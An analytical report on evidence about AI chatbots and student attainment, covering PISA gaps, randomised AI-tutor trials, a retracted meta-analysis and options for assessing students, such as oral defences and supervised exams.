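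The fixed time may reconcile the American and Chinese results. Contractor and Reyes distinguish between how long students study and how much they learn in a given time. Their experiment held the time roughly constant and found that students learned more with AI. In China, users who spent as long on homework as non-users had about the same exam results, but most users spent less time and did worse. Both results make sense if the main danger of a chatbot is that it lets students stop working sooner. The Turkish result is harder to explain this way, because those students fell behind even though their session had a fixed length. They had a list of problems to solve and a tool that could supply the answers, so they could fill the time without thinking much.

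### Other studies of general-purpose chatbots

A randomised trial by Barcaui in Brazil shows that a learning loss from using a chatbot can outlast the study session. Business students studied AI concepts with or without unrestricted ChatGPT and took a surprise test about six weeks later. The ChatGPT group scored 11 percentage points lower, or 0.68 standard deviations, according to the blogger maroffo (2026) in *The word permanent isn't in the paper*. Maroffo considers the trial sound but warns against applying its result to other subjects and students.

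*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian and colleagues, 2026) compares types of math problem rather than chatbot users with non-users. Students can easily paste a word problem into a chatbot, but not an interactive graph. The study used ten years of records from the mathematics program ALEKS, whose publisher, McGraw Hill, employs at least two of the researchers. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time spent on word problems fell by 31.3% among high-school students, 26.9% among college students and 9.0% among middle-schoolers, and did not change detectably in fifth grade. In supervised tests, where chatbots were harder to use, students also did worse on word problems relative to graph problems.

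Differences between students who use chatbots and those who don't cannot produce this pattern, because it compares two types of problem, not two types of student. However, hasty reading could also cause it. The OECD found that more students now read hastily and answer wrongly, and these students would also finish word problems sooner and get more of them wrong. The program did not record who used a chatbot.

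Studies that only compare users with non-users are less convincing. *Generative AI Usage and Exam Performance* (2024) reports lower exam scores among students who wrote case studies with AI. The researchers measured AI use before the exam, so a bad result could not have caused it. They acknowledge that disengaged or poorly prepared students might both use AI and do badly in exams, yet conclude that they measured an effect of AI. Students who were repeating the course also improved less if they used AI, which strengthens the case somewhat. But a repeating student who still isn't working hard might both use AI and fail again for that reason.

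Research on high-school students found that the availability of ChatGPT had little impact on average scores, which is evidence against a large loss for every student who has access to a chatbot. The average could still hide losses among heavy users, especially if other students gained.

### The research as a whole

Riley's figure of 20 credible causal studies among more than 800 papers comes from *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a March 2026 review by Stanford SCALE. Many of the other papers only describe how people use AI and do not try to establish its effects, so their absence from the 20 does not mean they are bad. In a November update, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford raised the number of credible causal studies to 52. Of the 868 papers they added, 201 used experiments or similar designs, and only 32 of those met the Stanford standard.

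Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, though neither use helps consistently. They cite Bastani and colleagues and a study of American undergraduates by Kosmyna and colleagues as evidence that general-purpose chatbots can do harm. They also cite evidence of gains from Contractor and Reyes, and from Anand and Idan, who found that American college students learned more with a general-purpose chatbot. Students who were better at prompting it and checking its answers gained the most.

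The studies that found gains were done in colleges, so they are weak evidence about 15-year-olds. Most of the newly added studies were also done in colleges and universities. Evidence of long-term gains is even more limited, because the follow-up tests in the studies that found lasting benefits came after a few days or a week.

In May 2025, the journal Humanities and Social Sciences Communications published a much more favourable meta-analysis by Wang and Fan, which has since been retracted. A meta-analysis pools the results of earlier studies; this one combined 51 and put the benefit of ChatGPT for learning at 0.867 standard deviations. Researchers cited it more than 500 times, according to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026). Government Technology reported that Wang and Fan suggested that governments could promote ChatGPT in schools and universities.

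The journal retracted the article on 22 April 2026. Its editor wrote in the *Retraction Note* that discrepancies in the analysis had undermined confidence in the conclusions, and that Wang and Fan had not replied to letters about the retraction. Strömberg and colleagues cited the article two months later, though their results don't depend on it.

Even a corrected calculation would probably not have supported the conclusion. According to NEPC, Lawson and colleagues separately examined the studies behind this meta-analysis and another one, and found that most did not give the ChatGPT group and the comparison group similar teaching. If one class gets ChatGPT along with new exercises and more feedback, and the other gets its usual lessons, the difference in their scores is weak evidence of ChatGPT's effect. The retraction removes a large claimed benefit from the evidence, but it is not evidence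 that ChatGPT does harm.

### How much of the PISA gap chatbots could explain

This table puts the main results in standard deviations, with a minus sign where chatbot users did worse.

| Comparison | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| PISA science, daily drafting against none | −0.28 |
| Strömberg and colleagues, monthly mathematics exams | −0.84 |
| Strömberg and colleagues, entrance exams, average user, all subjects | −0.3 to −0.5 |
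| Barcaui, test after about six weeks | −0.68 |
| Contractor and Reyes, test after a week | +0.21 |

The PISA figure is a gap between groups, while the others are estimates of AI's effect. The OECD's averages make it very unlikely that the estimated losses carry over to PISA. If they did, chatbots could explain the whole gap, because most of the losses are larger than it.

The average PISA science score in OECD countries was stable from 2022 to 2025, although chatbots are just as common there as in the Chinese county, with 86% of students using one for at least one of the purposes PISA covered. If AI had lowered results in OECD countries as much as it lowered the county's monthly marks, PISA should have shown it. A 9.9% fall in the county's average mathematics mark is about 0.38 standard deviations, equivalent to some 38 PISA points. One reason for the difference may be that the county's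 monthly exams often repeat the kinds of question set for homework, while PISA tests whether students can apply science in unfamiliar situations.

The entrance exams are more like PISA, because they cover several years of work and outsiders set them. If the average user's loss of 5% to 7% applied equally to each subject, it would equal about 14 to 24 PISA points in mathematics or physics, close to the average PISA gap of around 20 points. But because so many students use chatbots, losses of this size would still have lowered the OECD average by more than 10 points.

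A smaller effect could have gone unnoticed. For example, recovery from the pandemic could have hidden a 5-point fall in the science average. If half of students use chatbots for set tasks and only their scores fell, those scores would have fallen by 10 points on average, which is half of the 20-point gap.

The pattern by frequency of use suggests a similar limit on how much of the gap chatbots cause. In China, the loss was six times as large for the heaviest users as for the lightest. In PISA, even students who use a chatbot for a set task only once or twice a year trail non-users, and such rare use can hardly have caused that gap. Users as a whole trail non-users by about 20 points, and students who use a chatbot for drafting every day trail by 28, so daily drafting is associated with only about 8 additional points. This is a rough guide, because the two gaps do not cover exactly the same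 tasks and daily users may differ from occasional ones in other ways.

Chatbot use therefore plausibly causes up to about 10 points of the PISA science gap, or 0.1 standard deviations, and most of the rest probably reflects differences in which students use chatbots. This is a judgement based on several uncertain assumptions, and the true effect could be zero. The estimate is an average, so a student who outsources most of their homework could lose far more than 10 points, while one who asks for explanations and keeps working could lose nothing or gain. The effect on reading could be larger, since the fall in the OECD average after 2022 leaves more room for harm from chatbots.

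## Whether AI tutoring tools and teacher guidance raise attainment

The OECD believes chatbots help when they are built or used for teaching and students learn to judge their output. The Turkish experiment gave weak support for purpose-built tools, because a chatbot that gave hints did no harm but did not raise test scores. But the experiment covered only a few practice sessions, and a tutor may need longer to make a difference. Three trials published in 2026 lasted from eight weeks to two years. Students with access to an AI tutor gained 0.26 standard deviations in Sierra Leone and less than 0.1 in Tennessee, but lost 0.37 at the University of Maryland.

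### Teacher-led lessons in Sierra Leone

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ran its trial with Fab AI, an organisation that works on technology for the world's lowest-achieving learners. *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team, Google and Fab AI, 2026) covers 1,763 students in grades 7 and 8, all aged 13 or older, at 12 government-supported schools. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the mathematics classes in each school and grade to use Gemini, Google's chatbot, while the rest continued with ordinary lessons. Students using Gemini had access only to its Guided Learning mode, which mostly replies with questions and rarely gives solutions.

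For eight weeks, teachers in the trial used Gemini in two of the four weekly mathematics periods. They set the objectives for each period, wrote the opening prompts and led a class discussion at the end. In between, students worked in pairs, with one typing and the other taking notes. The researchers had asked for 12 hours of use, and classes averaged about 15. Conversations in which students mainly wanted a solution made up a quarter of all messages in the first week, but 5% over the whole trial.

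An outside consultancy, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the trial's opening and closing mathematics tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini. After adjusting for starting scores, the Gemini classes finished 0.26 standard deviations ahead. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the benefit could be tiny or very large. The Gemini classes happened to start 0.17 standard deviations behind. Without the adjustment, their final lead was 0.22 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

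The results behind this average also differed by grade. Grade 8 students gained about 0.35 standard deviations, whereas grade 7 students with Gemini did slightly worse than those without it. This difference appears only in an appendix. It may be due to chance, since there were only 16 grade 7 classes, but the OECD's view does not explain why teacher-led AI would work in one grade and fail in the grade below.

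According to the researchers, the overall gain equals 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. That is a lot for eight weeks of lessons, but the figure is high partly because students in those countries usually learn little in a year. In the trial's comparison classes, scores barely changed between the two tests.

### Remedial mathematics in Tennessee

Khan Academy, a non-profit website with free lessons and exercises, has an AI tutor called Khanmigo that asks guiding questions and withholds answers. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested the two together over two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The students were behind in mathematics and already attended remedial sessions, scheduled daily for 25 to 40 minutes. Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose one or two of the three grades in each school to use Khan Academy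 with Khanmigo. The other grades kept their usual remedial teaching, which in 14 of the 18 schools included practice software without an AI tutor.

The programme raised scores on the district's regular mathematics test by about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year, and by about 0.08 in the second year. Students leave the remedial sessions once they catch up, but Oreopoulos and Low kept counting them, so these averages include many students who had stopped using the programme. The implied gain for a student who took part throughout the second year is 0.14 standard deviations. These figures come from 53 randomly assigned grade groups and a single test. The researchers also registered the state's annual mathematics test as a main outcome, but those results were not yet final when they published in August.

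Even the 0.14 does not isolate the AI tutor's effect, because students in the chosen grades did about 30 more minutes of Khan Academy practice a week. Their gains are close to what earlier research on Khan Academy without Khanmigo would predict for that much practice.

The students also made little use of the tutor, Khanmigo. Although 96% wrote to it at least once in the second year, the median student sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days and used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on a suggested prompt, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

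In January 2026 Khan Academy began opening its AI tutor, Khanmigo, automatically beside the exercises, but this did not detectably change how often students wrote to it. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an American education news site, that Khanmigo is ready for a keen student who wants a good tutor, but that "most students don't use it that way". The trial is therefore good evidence of what happens when a school provides an AI tutor, but poor evidence of how the tutor affects students who talk to it.

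### A study assistant at the University of Maryland

*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in autumn 2025. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose half of them to offer a study assistant that combined GPT-4o with course materials. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had the assistant. A later version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, estimates that grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower across all courses, a difference that was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

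Students with access also participated less in online course activities such as quizzes and discussions, by 0.90 standard deviations. An obvious explanation is that they relied on the assistant and neglected the course.

But Bartanen (2026), an education professor, notes in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of students with access ever opened the assistant, and that about 40% of those had a single session. If the whole loss of 0.37 standard deviations came from use, and use was equally rare in that group of courses, each user would have had to lose about 2.5 standard deviations, enough to take an average student to the bottom 1% of the class. Bartanen thinks readers could reasonably dismiss the result on these grounds.

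The assistant might still have harmed students who never opened it, for example if some took its presence as permission to use ChatGPT. Chance differences between instructors are at least as plausible an explanation. Instructors set the online activities and award the grades, so a strict marker lowers the results of a whole class, and with only 15 instructors in each group, a few strict markers could matter. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) quotes the university's provost, Jennifer King Rice, as saying "we don't have clear findings from the study". The university has held the assistant back from the rest of its students.

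The trial is also a poor test of tutoring, because most classes had something close to a general-purpose chatbot with the course notes attached. The assistant gave direct answers by default, and only two instructors had its tutoring mode switched on at the end of the term. Liu and colleagues classed about 74% of students' requests as seeking information, explanations or solutions, and 0.7% as seeking feedback on their own work.

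### What could explain the different results

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who directed the use | Teachers, in planned lessons | Students, during compulsory practice | Students, in their own time |
| Actual use | About 15 hours per class | No messages on most practice days for the median student | About 15% of students ever opened it |
| Comparison group | Ordinary lessons | Usual remedial teaching, often with other software | The same or similar courses without the assistant |
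| Outcome | Separate mathematics test | District mathematics test | Final course grades |
| Effect in standard deviations | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | −0.37 |

In the table, students used AI tutors most where teachers planned it and least where everything was optional, and the results follow the same order. But the country, the students' age, the tool and the test also varied with the teacher's role, and any of these could have produced that order, so the table is not enough to conclude that AI tutors work when teachers direct their use.

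The Sierra Leone trial cannot, on its own, separate the effect of Gemini from that of teacher guidance, because no class used Gemini without a teacher's plan or followed the same plan without Gemini. The plan's paired work and closing discussion may have raised scores by themselves. The novelty of tablets may also have raised them, since teachers described students rushing to attend. The teachers' training cannot explain the difference in scores, because teachers in both groups received it.

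The effects in Sierra Leone and Tennessee may not differ, either. The confidence interval for Sierra Leone includes both Tennessee estimates, 0.08 and 0.14, so the data are consistent with the same modest effect in both places.

If the effects in Sierra Leone and Tennessee do differ, a likely reason is what students would otherwise have been doing. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, and the comparison classes made almost no measurable progress. In Tennessee, the comparison students had small-group teaching and often had other practice software. Oreopoulos and Low note that older software also helped most where it replaced especially weak teaching. They cite a trial in 11 Ghanaian schools in which two weekly sessions with an AI mathematics tutor produced a gain of about 0.36 standard deviations, which fits this explanation. Most students in OECD countries would lose more if a chatbot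 replaced half of their mathematics lessons, so the gain in Sierra Leone is a poor guide to how a tutor would affect them.

In Maryland the outcome was a course grade, while students in Sierra Leone and Tennessee took a separate test without the tutor. A course grade can include homework and participation, and Maryland's students could use other chatbots for their coursework whether or not they had the assistant. A fall in grades therefore doesn't show that students knew less.

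Another set of university trials found the opposite, that AI tools improved learning as measured by exams. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers 7,200 students in 55 science, technology and mathematics classes, whose instructors designed AI tools to suit their courses. The analysis of learning excluded classes that allowed AI in exams. These results are stronger evidence of what students learned than the Maryland grades.

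In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) also found a gain. Among 334 university students preparing for an exam with rewards for good results, those with an AI tutor scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than those with only a textbook. The rewards gave students a reason to learn from the tutor, which students doing remedial practice in Tennessee may not have had.

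An AI tutor can therefore raise attainment when students use it seriously. Giving students access was not enough to ensure this in Tennessee or Maryland, even though the Tennessee sessions were compulsory and had a teacher in the room. In Sierra Leone, the teacher set working with the chatbot as the task, and a pair of students could not complete the lesson without it.

### Trials of guidance and of lessons in judging AI output

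To test whether guidance matters, researchers have to give all students the same tool and only some of them the guidance. The few attempts have had mixed results. In a trial in American elementary schools that Oreopoulos and Low cite, human tutors persuaded children to use a reading program more, but the children's attainment did not rise. In a university experiment, guidance on how to use a chatbot raised final exam results by 0.21 standard deviations, while simply encouraging students to use it made no detectable difference.

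Guidance can also come from the way a program organises practice. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested mathematics practice in which students had to answer three questions in a row correctly. This rule alone did not improve later test results. Results were better when the routine included an AI tutor, but the gains were only marginally significant and came mostly on material students had practised.

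None of these experiments tested the lessons that the OECD recommends, in which students learn to judge what a chatbot produces. No published trial appears to have measured whether such lessons raise attainment. PISA found a 13-point advantage among daily users who had these lessons, but students were not randomly assigned to them, so the lessons may not explain the difference.

A proper trial would have to be large. Suppose the lessons added 13 PISA points, or about 0.13 standard deviations. The Sierra Leone estimate, from 48 classes, has a standard error of 0.115, so that study would probably have missed an effect of this size. For an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need to cut the standard error to about 0.046, which would take roughly 300 similar classes. They would also need to use an ordinary science test without AI, because a test of whether students can spot a chatbot's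 mistakes would only measure whether they had learned the content of the lessons, not whether they knew more science.

### Which students gain

The students who gained most in Sierra Leone were already good at mathematics. The researchers estimated that a student who started one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, while a student who started one below gained only about 0.05. The lessons would therefore have widened the gap between these two students by about 0.4 standard deviations.

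*Teaching with Gemini* acknowledges this. The researchers want tools that help struggling students most, and they suspect that weak motivation, digital skills and reading held those students back. But poor readers gained about as much as good ones, which doesn't support the explanation about reading. The chat records could not explain much either, because pairs of students shared a device and the researchers could not match conversations to individual test scores. The stronger student in each pair may have done most of the thinking.

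In Tennessee, schools gave the programme only to students who were behind, so any gain slightly narrowed the gap with their classmates. Among those students, Oreopoulos and Low found no clear differences in who benefited, though they could have detected only large differences. They also cite research suggesting that weaker students learn less from each hour on Khan Academy. A school can still narrow the gap with a tool that suits stronger students better if it gives the tool, and time to use it, to the weaker ones.

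Some tools may be better at reaching such students. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes an AI tutor called Goblins, which 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona could use during 2025–26. It appeared to engage students with disabilities and those still learning English, perhaps because they could talk aloud to a cartoon version of their teacher, in Spanish if they wished. Half of the students solved at least two problems a week, and they later scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less. But this was not a randomised trial, so the regular users may have been more motivated to begin with. Only 6% of students used it for half an hour a week or more.

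At Maryland, Liu and colleagues estimated that first-generation students, whose parents did not go to university, lost more than twice as much as other students. But if access did not cause the overall loss, we can learn little about AI from this difference. The pattern was different in the Chinese exam records, where students mostly used general-purpose chatbots and the strongest third lost more than the weakest. Whether AI widens gaps seems to depend on the tool and on who gets it, so a finding from one setting may not hold in another.

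### Developers' evaluations of their own products

Google employees led the research in Sierra Leone on Google's own product, with funding from the company's charitable arm, Google.org, and from the Gates Foundation. As precautions, they registered the analysis plan in advance, had Fab AI lead the evaluation of the lessons' impact, and had another outside firm collect the data. Oxford MeasurEd scored the tests without knowing who had used Gemini, so it is hard to see how Google could have biased the scores.

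Other parts of the report are harder to verify. It describes the teaching in the conversations as high quality, but another Gemini model classified them. The researchers also dropped a planned analysis by mathematics topic because, they said, the test had too few questions on each. That reason is plausible, but outside researchers cannot check such choices without access to the trial's data, which they don't have.

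*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports an earlier British trial that Google ran with Eedi, involving 165 students on Eedi's mathematics platform. Expert human tutors checked each of the AI's messages before students saw it. Students who used the AI did at least as well as those with human tutors alone, but the results may not apply to schools that use the AI without expert tutors to check its messages.

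Khan Academy did not design or run the Tennessee trial, as its founder stresses in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* (Khan, 2026). But Khan chose the most favourable of the main estimates, calling 0.14 "the number I want to anchor on". That figure is fair for students who take part for a full year, and a school might well think the gain worth about $15 per student. The figure would be misleading for Khanmigo, which Khan had earlier called a "non-event" for most students.

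Developers sometimes publish unfavorable results about their own tools, as Maryland did. The university built the assistant, and its provost commissioned the trial and co-wrote the paper.

A developer's influence on a trial may matter most in the choice of comparison. Schools considering an AI tutor need to know how much more students learn with it than from the same lessons or practice without AI, and none of the three large trials tested this. A company that sells the tutor has little reason to fund such a trial, because it might show that most of the gain came from the teacher's planning or the extra practice.

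## How schools should assess students who have chatbots

Teachers use homework and coursework marks to judge what students know. A student with a chatbot can now earn a good mark for work they could not do alone, so several governments, exam bodies and teachers want to change how schools assess students.

### Who called for new assessment

The press was mainly responsible for connecting these plans with the PISA results. In its article on the chatbot gap, The Star also mentioned a ban on AI tools for younger pupils in New York City, a warning by the head of England's exams regulator about coursework, and a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). All three came before the results, as did the Danish government's decision on 6 August 2026 to make students defend their essays aloud.

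MIT's August 2026 report concluded that the university will need to redesign its teaching, assessment and student support because AI can complete most undergraduate tasks. If AI can do that at MIT, it can also do almost any written homework a school could set. This conclusion is based on what AI can do, so it would hold even if PISA had found no gap in scores.

Educators made further proposals after the results came out. In October, the American teacher Roselyn Baronia said in International Education News' *I Felt Like I Was Losing My Role in the Classroom* (2026) that AI could do almost every activity in her programming course. She added an oral defence to one coding assignment. Ten deans of European business schools also favoured oral defences and live exams because written work had become "an unreliable signal of independent thinking", according to ResponseSource's press release *AI weakens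 written assessments, driving a return to live exams*. In November, academics at an Irish conference warned that AI threatens to undermine university qualifications and suggested spending public money on controlling its use, according to The Irish Times' *AI threatens to undermine third-level qualifications, conference hears* (2026).

Few of these people appear to have relied on PISA. Baronia started from problems with her own students, and the deans started from doubts about who had done the thinking. The OECD's request to schools was more about teaching than assessment. At the *International launch of PISA 2025* (2026), Cormann asked schools to teach students to check a chatbot's answers against reliable sources.

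### What PISA adds to the argument

The argument for new assessment is that if a chatbot can do the homework, the mark no longer shows what the student knows. A student can then fall behind without their marks falling, and the teacher finds out too late to help. For example, a student who stopped understanding algebra might once have dropped from 75% to 55% in homework, and a good teacher would have noticed. If the student hands in a chatbot's answers, the marks might rise to 90% instead.

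PISA supports only part of this. Students who use chatbots for set tasks score lower on average in its supervised test, but the OECD did not compare those scores with homework marks, nor did it compare methods of assessment. The evidence that homework marks can hide falling attainment comes from the Chinese county, where they rose while exam results fell.

Chatbots can make homework marks misleading even if they don't harm learning. If a struggling student uses a chatbot and ends up knowing exactly as much as before, the homework mark is still too high. If the PISA gap exists because struggling students are more likely to use chatbots, the problem is more serious, because the students most likely to hide their difficulties this way are the ones who most need help.

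New assessments will not necessarily make students learn more. In the Chinese county, monthly exams revealed the losses, but many students still outsourced their homework.

### The warning from England's exams regulator

Ian Bauckham, the head of England's exam regulator, Ofqual, is mainly concerned about coursework that students write at home over several weeks. Little of it remains in England, but it makes up 20% of A-levels in English and history, which students take at about 18. Schools Week's *Ofqual boss signals anxiety to DfE about AI in A-level coursework* reported in January 2026 that he had raised the risk with the education department and ordered an internal study of it. According to EdCentral's *Student AI confessions prompted rethink, says Bauckham*, he stepped up this work after students told him they used AI but were too afraid to tell their teachers.

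In March, Ofqual told exam boards to strengthen their checks on who had written coursework and to reply by the end of the month (*Letter to awarding organisation chief executives about malpractice*, 2026). In April, Bauckham told Booth, a Schools Week reporter, that scrapping extended-writing coursework was "never off the table". That summer he promised "far, far more scrutiny" of written coursework in England's new qualifications (Dyson, *More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*, 2026).

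Bauckham returned to the subject in November in a Schools Week article, *Pupils using AI to do coursework are cheating themselves* (2026). He wrote that teachers now have to look for an uncharacteristic style, a sudden rise in quality or a piece much longer than they expected. They also have to decide when a suspicion is strong enough to report to the exam board.

Nobody knows how common this cheating is. Exam boards report about 5,000 cases of malpractice a year to Ofqual, and almost half involve phones or other devices in exam halls. Detected cases of AI misuse remain relatively few, which could mean that few students cheat or that few teachers can prove it. The students' confessions and anecdotes from teachers point to the second explanation. In *What's next for English assessment?* (2025), the education writer Alex Quigley mentions two teacher friends who, within a fortnight, both had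 to confront A-level students about hidden AI use. But such anecdotes can't show how much coursework is affected.

Suppose a student would earn 60% on their coursework without help, but gets 85% with a chatbot. Coursework counts for a fifth of the A-level, so their overall mark rises by 5 percentage points, which could move them up a grade if they were already near the boundary.

### Why detection software does not settle the matter

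Schools have reason to change their assessments because software can't reliably identify a chatbot's writing. In England, the *Senior leadership team briefing pack* (2026) for schools calls detecting misuse "a challenging issue" and asks leaders to find out which of their courses include coursework and to brief staff on the rules.

Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven early AI detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays as AI-written, but very few essays by American eighth-graders. A school that relied on such software would have accused its immigrant students far more often than their classmates.

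The best detectors have improved a great deal since then. Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and a free one. The most accurate, Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse on longer passages, while the free detector wrongly flagged many human texts. Error rates may differ for a 15-year-old's history essay, because the test used texts such as reviews and news articles, and chatbots have changed since.

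Even a detector with a low error rate will lead to some false accusations if a school checks every essay. Turnitin, which sells a detector to many schools and universities, said in 2023 that it wrongly flagged less than 1% of human-written documents and missed about 15% of AI text. Suppose a teacher's 120 students each hand in ten essays a year, and a chatbot wrote a tenth of them. At those rates, the software would catch 102 of the 120 chatbot essays and wrongly flag about 11 of the 1,080 others. About one accusation in ten would be false, and the student would have no easy way to disprove it.

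Teachers can't be relied on to spot AI-written work. Scarfe and colleagues (2024) secretly submitted AI-written answers to unsupervised online exams at the University of Reading, in England, and markers failed to flag 94% of them.

Even a perfect AI detector would not be enough, because many courses allow some AI use. According to a debate article in Omnibus, the newspaper of Aarhus University in Denmark, no tool can reveal how much AI a student used. Two students may hand in equally polished essays when one used a chatbot only to correct spelling and the other had it write the essay, then changed a few words. Detection can justify talking to a student, but it is weak grounds for a penalty.

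### Supervised written exams

The simplest response is to have students write in front of a teacher, without AI. Many Israeli teachers have moved assessment back into the classroom because of AI, according to Israel National News' *AI pushes Israeli teachers to bring exams back into the classroom* (2026).

*International approaches to the assessment of writing in the age of AI* (Mackinnon, 2026), a review for Scotland's exam body, describes how exam systems differ in the unsupervised work they allow. In England, exams alone determine the grade in GCSE English, which students take at about 16. In Northern Ireland, students can research part of their English GCSE at home, but they write the final version under supervision with only an unmarked copy of the text. Norway stopped letting students bring prepared notes into exams in spring 2025 because a chatbot might have written them.

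Supervising an exam makes it much clearer who wrote the answers, but doesn't make the grading more accurate. Ofqual estimated in 2018 that 96% of mathematics students in England received the grade a senior examiner would have given, but only 52% of students did in the combined A-level in English language and literature. Even without cheating, an exam in an essay subject can therefore give many students a grade that a senior examiner would change.

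Supervision can also fail. Mackinnon warns that smart glasses and tiny earpieces may defeat even strict exam rules. Remote supervision is even weaker. Mexico's national university held its entrance exam online under remote monitoring, found an unusual number of high marks, and had to retest about 58,000 applicants, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian report *Усний захист і повторні іспити* (2026).

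The main drawback of a timed exam is that it can't show whether a student can improve an argument over several weeks. Some respondents to Norway's consultation feared that teachers would also stop using digital methods in lessons to prepare students for exams without them. Short supervised tests avoid some of these problems. A ten-minute quiz on last night's homework doesn't replace an essay, but it quickly shows who understood the work and gives students practice in recalling what they learned.

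### Oral questioning about submitted work

Teachers can let students write at home and then question them about the result. A student who wrote their own essay should be able to explain why they chose an example or what would weaken their conclusion, but a student who submitted a chatbot's essay without reading it probably can't.

Denmark has adopted oral defences nationwide. *Danish high schoolers will have to verbally defend written assignments* (Orie, 2026) reports that students in upper secondary education, which starts at about 16, must now defend any exam they write at home. The rule took effect immediately and covers, among others, some 9,000 students on a two-year preparatory programme. Students have to explain the content, argument, method and conclusions of their work, according to InternetUA. The government also wants students to do more of their writing at school, with teachers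 monitoring their screens, according to The Guardian's *Students using AI to cheat will face stricter rules, says Danish government* (2026).

Some systems already gave oral work more weight. In Singapore, groups of students aged about 17 present a project and then answer questions for 20 to 25 minutes. The presentation and questions count for half the mark, so a chatbot's written summary would earn a group only part of the credit.

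The evidence on the reliability of oral assessment is mixed. Huxham and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 99 biology students at a Scottish university to answer the same questions aloud or in writing. Those who answered aloud got clearly higher marks, so a school can't treat oral and written marks as interchangeable. England stopped counting speaking and listening towards GCSE English grades in 2014 because Ofqual doubted that schools marked them consistently. An oral check is easier to defend when the teacher uses it only to confirm that the student understands the work, and marks the writing separately.

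The biggest drawback of questioning students individually is the time it takes. A teacher with four classes of 30 who questions each student for ten minutes needs 20 hours for a single assignment, about as long as many full-time teachers spend in the classroom in a week. If the teacher does this during lessons, each class loses five hours of teaching, and someone has to keep the other 29 students working.

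Questioning a random sample of students would take less time. Norway does something similar with exams. In most subjects, only about a fifth of students have to sit one, and they find out 48 hours in advance. The table applies random sampling to the teacher with 120 students, who draws a new sample for each assignment.

| Students questioned | Time per assignment | Chance that a student faces questions at least once in five assignments |
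|---|---|---|
| All | 20 hours | 100% |
| Half | 10 hours | 97% |
| A fifth | 4 hours | 67% |

Giving oral checks to only a sample of students could deter cheating with a fifth of the work of checking everyone, but the teacher would not learn what the other students know. Sampling would suit a school that mainly wants students to do their own work, but it would be unfair for a qualification if an oral check could lower the grade.

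Even four hours may be too many for some schools. Education International notes that about four in ten students in OECD countries attend schools whose principals say that a lack of teachers hinders teaching. These shortages are more common in disadvantaged schools, so a national rule on oral checks would be hardest to follow where students most need their teachers' time. Oral questioning can also be unfair to students who are anxious, stammer or are still learning the language, because they may struggle to explain work they wrote entirely themselves.

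Baronia's oral defence shows that one teacher can run such an assessment for a single assignment. International Education News' *Be Honest, Grow With Your Students* (2026) describes how her students reacted, but one course is not enough to show whether the defence measured their programming more accurately than a written test would have.

### Marking drafts and process

A third option is to look at how students produced the work. Scotland has required this in English since 2024–25. Students must write the first draft of each portfolio piece in class, and they continue independently once the teacher has reviewed it, according to SQA, the exam body now called Qualifications Scotland. The draft earns no marks, but it gives the teacher a sample of the student's writing to compare with the final version.

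After the first year, SQA (2025) reported that the change "did not affect performance" in Higher English, a course for students of about 17. This is reassuring about the effect of supervision on honest students, but less so about cheating. If many students had previously handed in a chatbot's work and the rule had stopped them, marks should have fallen. Perhaps few students had cheated, or those who did now use a chatbot after the first draft, but we can't tell which from the average mark.

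Qualifications Scotland believes its approach is working well at present, but it designed the approach, so an outside evaluation would be more convincing. A useful evaluation would compare students' supervised drafts with their final pieces and check whether the largest improvements come from students who do much worse in the exam.

Other systems give marks for the process. England's Extended Project Qualification, an independent project worth about half an A-level, counts a record of the student's planning and progress as evidence, along with a presentation. In British Columbia, students build portfolios of writing that include their reflections. Mackinnon suggests that AI tools are often worse at imitating this process than at producing a finished essay. This is now a weak safeguard because a student can ask a chatbot for three rough drafts, a list of abandoned ideas and a thoughtful reflection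 on what went wrong. Process marks therefore mean little unless the teacher sees at least some of the process.

Teachers also find portfolios hard to mark consistently. When the American state of Vermont introduced them in the early 1990s, Koretz and colleagues (1994) found that two teachers' scores for the same work correlated at only about 0.4 on average in the first year, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Clearer marking guides can make scores more consistent, but training teachers and reading every draft take time. New Zealand relied heavily on assessment throughout the year, and complaints about teachers' workload and too much assessment are among the reasons it is now replacing its school certificate.

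### Separating supervised tasks from tasks with AI

A school can also accept that students will use AI at home and stop relying on homework to show what they can do alone. It then uses supervised tasks to assess that, and sets other tasks in which students may use a chatbot openly. The University of Sydney in Australia calls this a "two-lane" approach.

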